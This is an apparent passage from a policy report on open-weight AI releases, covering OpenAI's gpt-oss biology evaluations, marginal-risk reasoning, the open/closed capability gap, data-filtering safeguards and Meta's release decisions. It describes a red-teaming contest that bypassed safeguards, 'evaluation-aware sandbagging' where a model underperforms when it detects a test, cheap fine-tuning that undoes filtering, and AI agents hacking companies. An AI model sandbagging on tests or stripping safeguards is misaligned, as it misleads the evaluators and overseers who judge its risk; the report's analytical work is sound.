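SecureBio's own tests of gpt-oss didn't cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. So OpenAI's claim that the release didn't significantly advance what open models can do in biology depends largely on comparisons it ran itself.

### Evidence from after the release

On the day it published the weights, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b with $500,000 in prizes, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Red teaming means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. More than 600 teams took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), and some entrants found ways around the model's safeguards.

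The contest couldn't have stopped the release, because the weights were already public. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) described it as part of a shift towards evaluating models alongside rapid product launches. The contest also used the smaller model, which OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned for misuse, and rewarded people for finding new flaws rather than for measuring how much the model could help someone make a weapon. Its results are useful to businesses that build on gpt-oss, but they are little help in judging whether OpenAI's rating was correct.

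One entry bears on the reliability of tests in general. ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, reports an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability when its input looks like a test. If gpt-oss-120b did this too, its ordinary scores could understate its abilities. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning should have reduced the problem, because it rewarded the model for succeeding at the kinds of tasks used in the tests.

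Scientific peer review also came after the release. ICLR 2026 accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues, one of 13,763 submissions it decided on, using about 18,000 reviewers. Acceptance is some evidence that specialists found the research sound and worth presenting. But OpenAI had withheld the altered weights and most details of the training, so reviewers couldn't have repeated the experiment. They were also reviewing the paper, and had no reason to decide whether OpenAI should have published the model. A software flaw disrupted the review process in November 2025 by exposing the names of authors and reviewers, and ICLR rolled back reviews and reassigned the area chairs who oversee them.

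Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addressed the rating in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He thought it about 25% likely that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, fit OpenAI's description of High capability in biology. He guessed 35% for o3, though OpenAI's case relies on o3 being below High. He thought OpenAI had chosen sensible reviewers and tested reasonably well, but he didn't accept that the results ruled out High capability, and he found it unclear what the reviewers thought of the overall conclusion.

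These are one informed reader's guesses, and the replies to his post could justify raising or lowering them. One commenter said that gpt-oss did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on standard ones and posed almost no risk, and Greenblatt accepted that it might be weaker than it looked. Another, who had worked in a biology laboratory, argued that existing tests can't settle the question because much of the skill is physical, such as knowing how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample.

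Greenblatt's post shows that at least one person outside OpenAI believed the danger was serious and still favoured releasing gpt-oss. He estimated that publishing it would cause roughly 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, an average over many possible futures. He tentatively supported the release because he thought it would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research. OpenAI's leaders may have reasoned in the same way, though their public case was that the added risk was small.

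### Whether a bad result could have stopped the release

The best evidence that the test could have blocked gpt-oss is that OpenAI's policy attached a consequence to failing it. OpenAI also let outsiders make the test more demanding. Weeks earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, which suggests that the company doesn't always resolve doubt in its own favor. But it could still launch ChatGPT agent with safeguards, whereas a High rating for gpt-oss would probably have meant abandoning the release or publishing a weaker model.

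Nobody outside OpenAI knows which scores would have counted as failure. People inside the company set the threshold, applied it and decided what to do about the result. They may have done this scrupulously, but the public evidence would look much the same if they had chosen the threshold only after seeing that gpt-oss would pass. An outsider can reasonably conclude that OpenAI tested the model seriously, but can be much less confident that the results determined whether OpenAI released it.

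Because the weights are public, another laboratory can fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for biology and try to get higher scores than OpenAI did. Higher scores would mean that OpenAI underestimated the danger, but it would still be unclear what the company would have done had it known.

OpenAI could answer that question with documents it should already have: the thresholds, proof of when it registered them, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice to leadership. For its next open model, it could give METR the thresholds before testing begins, then let METR see the final results and publish its verdict without OpenAI's approval. The most convincing evidence would be an open model that OpenAI had finished and wanted to release, but held back because it failed the tests.

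## The argument that a release adds little risk

A developer that believes AI could cause a catastrophe can publish a model's weights without contradicting itself if it thinks the release will add little risk. If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, someone looking for an open model to misuse could have downloaded DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 instead. On this view, the developer is responsible only for the marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds. The model's absolute risk, meaning all the harm it could help someone do, matters less because much of that harm was already possible.

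### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought researchers had been calling open models dangerous without saying what they were comparing the models with. For example, a language model might give accurate information about a pandemic virus, but people can also find such information on the internet.

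Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone assessing a kind of misuse should describe the likely attackers, how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work before looking for evidence that open models make things worse. The assessor should then consider how easily defences could adapt, and state any assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

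"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from early 2024, judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But it found a considerable added risk from sexualised images of real people, since open image models had made these much easier to produce and had already caused clear harm. The paper's method therefore doesn't always favour release. Some of its 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which have an interest in openness, though the finding about sexualised images goes against that interest.

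Kapoor and colleagues warned that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and doesn't cover unforeseen dangers. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. The 2023 extinction statement covers those scenarios, so a developer that relies on this framework leaves out part of what its leaders warned about.

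Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave more weight to marginal harm for gpt-oss than the company had for earlier models, because OpenAI could do so little once the weights were out. But permanence is also a reason to care about absolute risk, because the weights will still be available when a comparison with today's models is out of date. OpenAI did consider both marginal and absolute risk, since its High threshold is fixed.

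### The decision rule

Let B be the benefit of a release and L the loss if a catastrophe happens, both measured on the same scale. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the developer doesn't publish, and Δp the amount that publishing adds to it. Then:

Expected value of publishing = B − (p + Δp) × L

Expected value of not publishing = −p × L

Publishing is better if B > Δp × L.

The overall probability of catastrophe, p, cancels out. An executive who puts it at 20% and one who puts it at 0.01% should make the same decision if they agree on the other three quantities. An observer therefore can't infer from a release how likely the executive thinks a catastrophe is.

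But the two executives may disagree about Δp, because someone who thinks the world is close to disaster may also think that a release adds more risk. Suppose both believe a release would raise the existing risk by one millionth of its current level. Δp is then two in ten million for the executive who starts at 20% and one in ten billion, 2,000 times smaller, for the one who starts at 0.01%. In that case, their estimates of the overall risk do affect the decision.

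Even a tiny increase in the probability of catastrophe can mean a large expected loss of life. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a release adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 800 lives, and few companies would knowingly launch a product they expected to kill that many people. The expected loss would be larger if the developer also counted future generations.

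No benchmark can rule out a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe. Even if someone could run realistic trials of everything that might follow a release, they would need about 30 million trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance was lower than that. OpenAI's biology tests were far too small and imprecise to show this, and they measured only knowledge, which is one of several things an attacker needs.

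The claim that gpt-oss added little risk therefore depends mostly on reasoning about attackers. Most people who could do serious harm with gpt-oss could probably have done nearly as much with R1. This is a good reason to think the marginal risk is much smaller than the absolute risk, but a developer can't use it to determine whether Δp is one in ten million or one in a billion. On the same assumptions, the expected loss would be 800 lives in the first case and 8 in the second.

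A defender of open releases can reply that benefits should be counted the same way. If publishing a model has one chance in ten million of helping researchers prevent the same catastrophe, that is also worth 800 lives in expectation, and no benchmark can rule it out either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of R1 with letting independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that language models have improved bug-finding software, which helps defenders. Ordinary benefits also count, and people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Ryan Greenblatt tentatively supported its release based on this kind of reasoning.

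The reply is correct, but it leaves the rule without a clear answer because both sides now depend on guesses about tiny probabilities. An executive who wants to publish can choose guesses that favour publishing. The company also keeps much of the commercial benefit, while almost all of the loss would fall on other people, so a release can satisfy the rule for the company but not for everyone else.

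The benefits of a release also have to be measured against what existing models provide. If an attacker could use R1 as a good substitute for gpt-oss, a hospital or a safety researcher could probably use it as a fair one. A developer that claims a release adds little risk but great benefits has to explain the difference. OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss runs on a single graphics processor, though this would also help an attacker, and that it comes from an American company, which matters to customers who won't use a Chinese model.

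### The problem of successive releases

Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale of capability and the best open model is at 60. Developers then publish ten models, each 4 points better than the last. The tenth reaches 100, but the developer of each model, which may be a different company each time, could truthfully say that it is only slightly more capable than one already available.

Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and recommended that developers of open models consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A fixed threshold like OpenAI's solves the problem for a single developer, because that developer can stop at 96 regardless of what its rivals have done.

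A fixed threshold can't stop a developer's rivals from releasing their models. Once a rival has published a model, an equally risky one adds very little danger, and a developer that holds its own back may protect almost nobody. A developer that looks only at absolute risk may therefore give up real benefits for no gain in safety. But if developers all look only at marginal risk, their releases can together reach a dangerous level without anyone noticing. Using both standards is reasonable, though a developer then needs to decide in advance which one applies when they conflict.

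The example also treats each release as a separate event, but one developer's release may prompt another's. Journalists described gpt-oss as an answer to DeepSeek. If publishing a model that scores 64 makes a rival publish one that scores 68 three months sooner, the first release also added three months of access to the stronger model. But if the rival was going to publish a model that scores 64 a week later anyway, the first release added only a week of access to a model at that level. A full estimate of Δp would include these effects, which a comparison of benchmark scores on launch day leaves out.

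### How far open models are behind

The marginal risk of a new open model depends on which models are already public, and that has changed quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. In 2026 most measurements put the gap at 6 months or less.

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. In October, Epoch AI published a separate comparison of cyber skills, listed under *Open-weight models*.

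| Source | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

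AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills for open models released between January and September 2025. Its 2026 results came from 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and from simulated networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. It also warned that its findings don't apply to other capabilities, so a developer can't use them to argue that publishing a model with strong biology skills would add little risk.

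Open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that it had cut the gap from 6 to 9 months, a debated figure, to perhaps 3 to 5 months. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate its reliability in practice.

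Government testers found a larger gap in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% for progress towards exploiting them, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed, and about 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

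The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Forkast reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A year earlier, every model OpenAI tested on its own simulated networks had failed without hints. Open models have clearly improved at this kind of work, although the networks were different and AISI's have no active defenders.

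These scores probably understate what K3's release adds for an attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards before testing them, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove safeguards. An attacker would therefore choose between K3 with no effective restrictions and stronger models that may refuse to help or get them reported. But K3 needs much more hardware than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so loading them would take at least 18 of these processors, which an attacker could rent.

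### Whether this makes publishing safer

A cautious developer whose model is weaker than K3 adds less risk by publishing it now than it would have in 2025. The release also adds less benefit, because programmers who want the most capable open model already have a better one. The model can still be useful for other reasons, such as being small, well documented or acceptable to customers who avoid Chinese software.

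Another argument for publishing is that it sets an example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse before release. If cautious developers stop publishing, that practice may disappear from open models. An interviewee in the Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* called it a mistake for American companies to give up on open weights, though mainly because they could lose ground to Chinese models.

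A developer whose model is much stronger than K3 can't argue that similar models are already public. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the gap is four months, publishing the best closed model would give attackers its abilities about four months early. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warned that the gap between controlled and freely circulating models was shrinking. When the gap is shorter, such a release takes less time from defenders, but they also had less time to begin with.

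The hardest case is a model slightly better than the best open one but still below High. gpt-oss was roughly there in August 2025, when its release could attract users and still pass OpenAI's test. As open models approach High, fewer models can meet both conditions. On balance, K3 strengthens the case for publishing modest models, but the case for publishing a developer's best model remains about as weak as before.

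### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Once a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company can keep the weights private and rely on monitoring, or try to build safeguards that still work after someone retrains the model. It could also keep part of the model on its own servers, but then users couldn't run the whole model independently, so the release wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense.

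Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, so the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. Researchers who invent such safeguards often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that in outside tests the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

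In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning about dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained the models in the same way, except that they removed most of the text about dangerous biology from the training data for some of them.

To find that text, the team searched for terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. If a document contained at least two of the terms, the team used a small language model to decide whether to remove it. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second check and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training data.

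"Deep Ignorance" reports tests of models trained on data from which the researchers had removed text about dual-use biology. The test questions were harmless in themselves but stood in for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than unfiltered models, and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had quickly broken one of the other safeguards.

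OpenAI had found no benefit from halving several collections of biology text in gpt-oss's training data. Its result may differ from that of O'Brien and colleagues because of how much text each team removed. A model can still learn a lot from half of a large collection, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to, including many harmless documents. Their models were also much smaller and far less capable than gpt-oss, so their result may not carry over to a model near the High capability threshold.

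Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful information it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models could use it to answer questions about biological threats. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the right documents. This weakness matters for gpt-oss in particular because much of its improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from a web browser, which filtering doesn't block.

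In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The team trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

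Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, that also found larger effects in larger language models. Roland and colleagues used a different method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model so the developer can remove that part before release.

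The protection was uneven, and most of the effect was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one on the family that includes influenza, a much more obvious pandemic threat.

The filtering was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their training data. The largest model recovered its lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, for $47 to $79. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to deter a serious attacker.

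O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They thought the data might be a bigger obstacle, because the biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous material, though OpenAI assumed in its tests that an attacker could collect specialised data.

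## Meta: open releases by leaders who dismiss catastrophic risk

From 2023 to 2025, Meta published the weights of its main language models while its chief scientist called fears of an AI catastrophe ridiculous. Its releases were consistent with its public statements, so Meta is a useful comparison for OpenAI because it shows how a developer acts when it has not warned of catastrophe. The comparison became less clear in July 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it published, and Meta did not publish the weights of its next flagship model.

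### LeCun and Zuckerberg on catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected computers to overtake human intelligence eventually, but not for many years, and said that people could simply not build such a system if they found it unsafe. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI soon becoming an existential threat was "complete B.S." He thought cats understood the physical world better than language models did.

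LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people evolved to have that desire, and that engineers have no need to build it into machines. The usual reply is that a machine might seek power without desiring it, because power helps with almost any goal. LeCun did fear that a few companies would end up in control of AI. In October 2023 he called that outcome a catastrophe and accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for rules that would bring it about.

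Zuckerberg's argument is more political. In a Facebook broadcast in July 2017, he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible", because AI would save lives by diagnosing disease and preventing car crashes. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, he wrote that he was surprised to find so much "doom" among people developing AI, and that he didn't understand why anyone would rush to build a technology they expected to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance. Critics have the same suspicion of worried developers who release open weights, though Zuckerberg applied it to building AI at all.

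Yet the essay also has a section on existential risk, in which Zuckerberg describes the concern that AI might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril" and calls keeping control of it the "ultimate question". His answer is to have many competing AI systems check one another. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is a leading lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself. Someone who believes this has a reason to spread AI widely *because* it is dangerous, so Zuckerberg's open releases don't necessarily show that he saw no danger.

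Zuckerberg supports his answer with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. This is plausible for courts, where each side gets to reply, but less so for a pandemic, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders need time to make and distribute a vaccine however clever their software is. Zuckerberg treats biology separately. He says there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", though that would be too late for any weights Meta had already published.

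LeCun's confidence depended on a claim about what language models can do, which better models could refute, whereas no test result would refute Zuckerberg's argument, because more powerful AI only makes him more worried about who controls it. Zuckerberg's views also matter more for explaining Meta's releases, because he controls the company. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a start-up, and he left before Meta launched any Muse model, so those launches are not evidence of what LeCun believes.

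### Llama and the business case for openness

Meta gave approved researchers the first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. That July the company published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg explained why in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

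Several of Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama openly concerned Meta's own interests. Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected that if many companies built on Llama, they would improve the tools around it, as had happened when Meta shared its server designs and saved billions of dollars. He thought competition was so intense that publishing any one model gave away little advantage. Unlike companies such as OpenAI, Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them wouldn't undercut its revenue.

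On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders could scrutinise open models and find their faults. He also made the marginal-risk argument that anyone assessing the harm a model could do should first ask whether it helped more than a search engine would. He thought larger institutions with more computing power could hold smaller bad actors in check.

An executive who privately feared catastrophe could have found the business reasons just as attractive. The Llama releases are therefore weak evidence that Zuckerberg meant what he said about risk, even though they were consistent with his statements. His letter implies that if Meta began selling access to its models, it would lose one of its main reasons for giving them away, whatever anyone there thought about the danger.

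On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta would stop publishing its models if a model's abilities changed in some qualitative way that made publishing it irresponsible.

### What Meta tested, and when it said it would stop

Meta described its safety tests of Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). To study cyberattacks, it recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half not. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. For chemical and biological weapons, pairs of volunteers with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with the model and some without. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study.

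Unlike OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, these trials measured how much the model helped people. But Meta didn't report retraining Llama for misuse before running them. The weapons study tested only planning, so it couldn't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans in a laboratory.

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It set three levels of risk. The Tom's Guide article *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* noted that systems at the upper two, high and critical, could be too dangerous to release as they stood. Meta promised to stop developing any model at the critical level whose risk it couldn't mitigate.

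In the policy, Meta described how its own products might contribute to mass casualties, although its leaders had mocked talk of doom. The policy is weak evidence that they had become worried, because Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies.

The framework was also more lenient than OpenAI's because it counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta had described. A Meta model was unlikely to meet that test once a rival had published an equally capable one. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem for biology by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

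### The closed flagship

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter saying that he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence widely, but that it would "raise novel safety concerns" and Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* described this as a significant change, because Meta had treated open models as its main difference from rivals. Fortune (2025) compared the letter with his claim a year earlier that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future".

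The same day, Zuckerberg told investors that his thinking on open source hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything. He mentioned the safety reasons for withholding weights, but he also said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors.

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction, and reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta would offer selected partners API access and might open later versions.

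Meta had a good safety reason to keep Spark closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta couldn't rule out that Spark would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks in its framework. It brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" with refusals, systems for detecting persistent misuse, and monitoring of users over time. Meta couldn't have relied on any of these safeguards if it had published the weights.

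But this doesn't seem to be why Meta closed the model. Meta explained that it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. It would have needed that test to decide whether Spark was safe enough to publish. Executives might still have ruled out an open release earlier because they feared the result, but Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which describes the company's safety work, gives no reason for keeping Spark closed.

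Zuckerberg's August essay came closest to explaining the interruption. He wrote that Meta would resume publishing some models now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running." This suggests that Meta stopped partly for organisational reasons, while a new team rebuilt its methods.

Another explanation is commercial. *Life After Llama* describes the private API as a way for Meta to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't sell access to them. Once Meta was preparing to sell access, it kept its new model closed, as one would expect from his reasoning.

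### Open weights again, and a delay

Meta published Muse Glimmer on the same day as the August essay. The model can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Zuckerberg gave two main reasons for returning to open weights: they would keep power from concentrating in a few institutions, and America needed to lead a field in which Chinese developers were ahead. He also argued that open models help defenders. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This is a real benefit, and closed services refuse to help some of the people who need it most.

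Others thought Meta was seeking an advantage. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the essay as Meta's attempt to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. PPC Land (2026) counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. A company with that income can give models away more easily than one that depends on subscriptions.

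On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed a Muse launch "for several months to focus on safety and security". He didn't identify the model or give dates in the post, which ETV Bharat reproduced in *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). He argued that companies could slow down on their own without asking everyone else to, and called the delay "the right thing for people and for us".

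Zuckerberg's reasons didn't depend on catastrophe. He wrote that users won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers face large legal liabilities if their models cause harm. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Even an executive who considers extinction science fiction has reason to prevent such incidents.

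On 15 October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, while Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta called it the most capable open-weight model from an American company. In Meta's own comparison, it scored 76.4 on a coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, but did better than K3 at choosing and using tools.

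This release is harder to explain as caution. In July, Meta (2026) had found that, before safeguards, it couldn't rule out high risk from Muse Spark 1.1 in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity. Three months later it published a version of that model's successor, whose safeguards anyone can try to remove. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model had passed release criteria based on the company's framework. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss had shown that extra training is weak protection if it only makes a model refuse more. A convincing safety case would need evidence of what Spark Open can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

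Meta could argue that the release added little marginal risk. In April it had tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on practical steps towards a chemical or biological attack. The best open model scored higher than Spark on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. If those scores are a good guide, an attacker already had a reasonable substitute. But that was also true in April, when Meta kept Spark closed, so marginal risk alone can't explain why the company changed course.

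### Whether Meta's view of the danger changed

Meta arguably came to take catastrophic risk more seriously. Zuckerberg called doomsday talk irresponsible in 2017, but by 2025 he was warning of new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control, a danger LeCun had ridiculed, to weapons and cyberattacks. The company then rated its model high risk before safeguards. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

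Some of this has other explanations. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model escaping its developer's control. Meta therefore had a legal reason to cover the subject. The board's new power is a constraint on paper, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes that elect the directors. The change in his language is harder to dismiss, because no law made him write about humanity losing control of AI. He probably takes the danger more seriously than he did in 2017, but that doesn't mean Meta chose which weights to publish because of it.

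| Decision | If growing concern drove it | If business drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Meta rated it high risk before safeguards | Meta wanted to sell access |
| Muse Glimmer open, August 2026 | A small model is less dangerous | A small model attracts developers without replacing the flagship |
| Muse delayed, as disclosed in September 2026 | Meta needed time to make it safer | Meta feared lawsuits and losing users' trust |
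| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Extra training and existing open models made the added risk acceptable | Meta wanted to challenge Chinese open models and still had Muse Wonder to sell |

Concern about risk and business interests are both consistent with every decision, but on this evidence business interests explain the timing better. Concern about risk explains the closed launch of Spark better than it explains the opening of a version of Spark 1.2 six months later, when Meta had become less able to rule out high risk in its models. Business interests explain both decisions. By October, Meta had a stronger model to sell and was behind Chinese developers in open weights. Safety work may still have determined what Meta had to do to a model before publishing it.

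Meta has also held back weights for reasons unrelated to danger. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to make it enough of an improvement over earlier models.

If Meta withheld a small, unsellable model because fine-tuning had made it good at biology, that would be better evidence of concern.

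Meta's record shows that developers who don't warn of catastrophe don't consistently publish their best models. Meta did so when it had nothing to lose and stopped when it had something to sell. Estimating how likely an unworried company would have been to release gpt-oss therefore requires considering what it would have lost by doing so, and OpenAI lost little. Releases can also be misleading when considered on their own. In 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss six days after Zuckerberg's letter about being careful with open source. Someone who judged only by what each company was doing with its weights that week might have concluded that OpenAI had stopped worrying about AI just as Meta had begun to.

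## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI treat model weights

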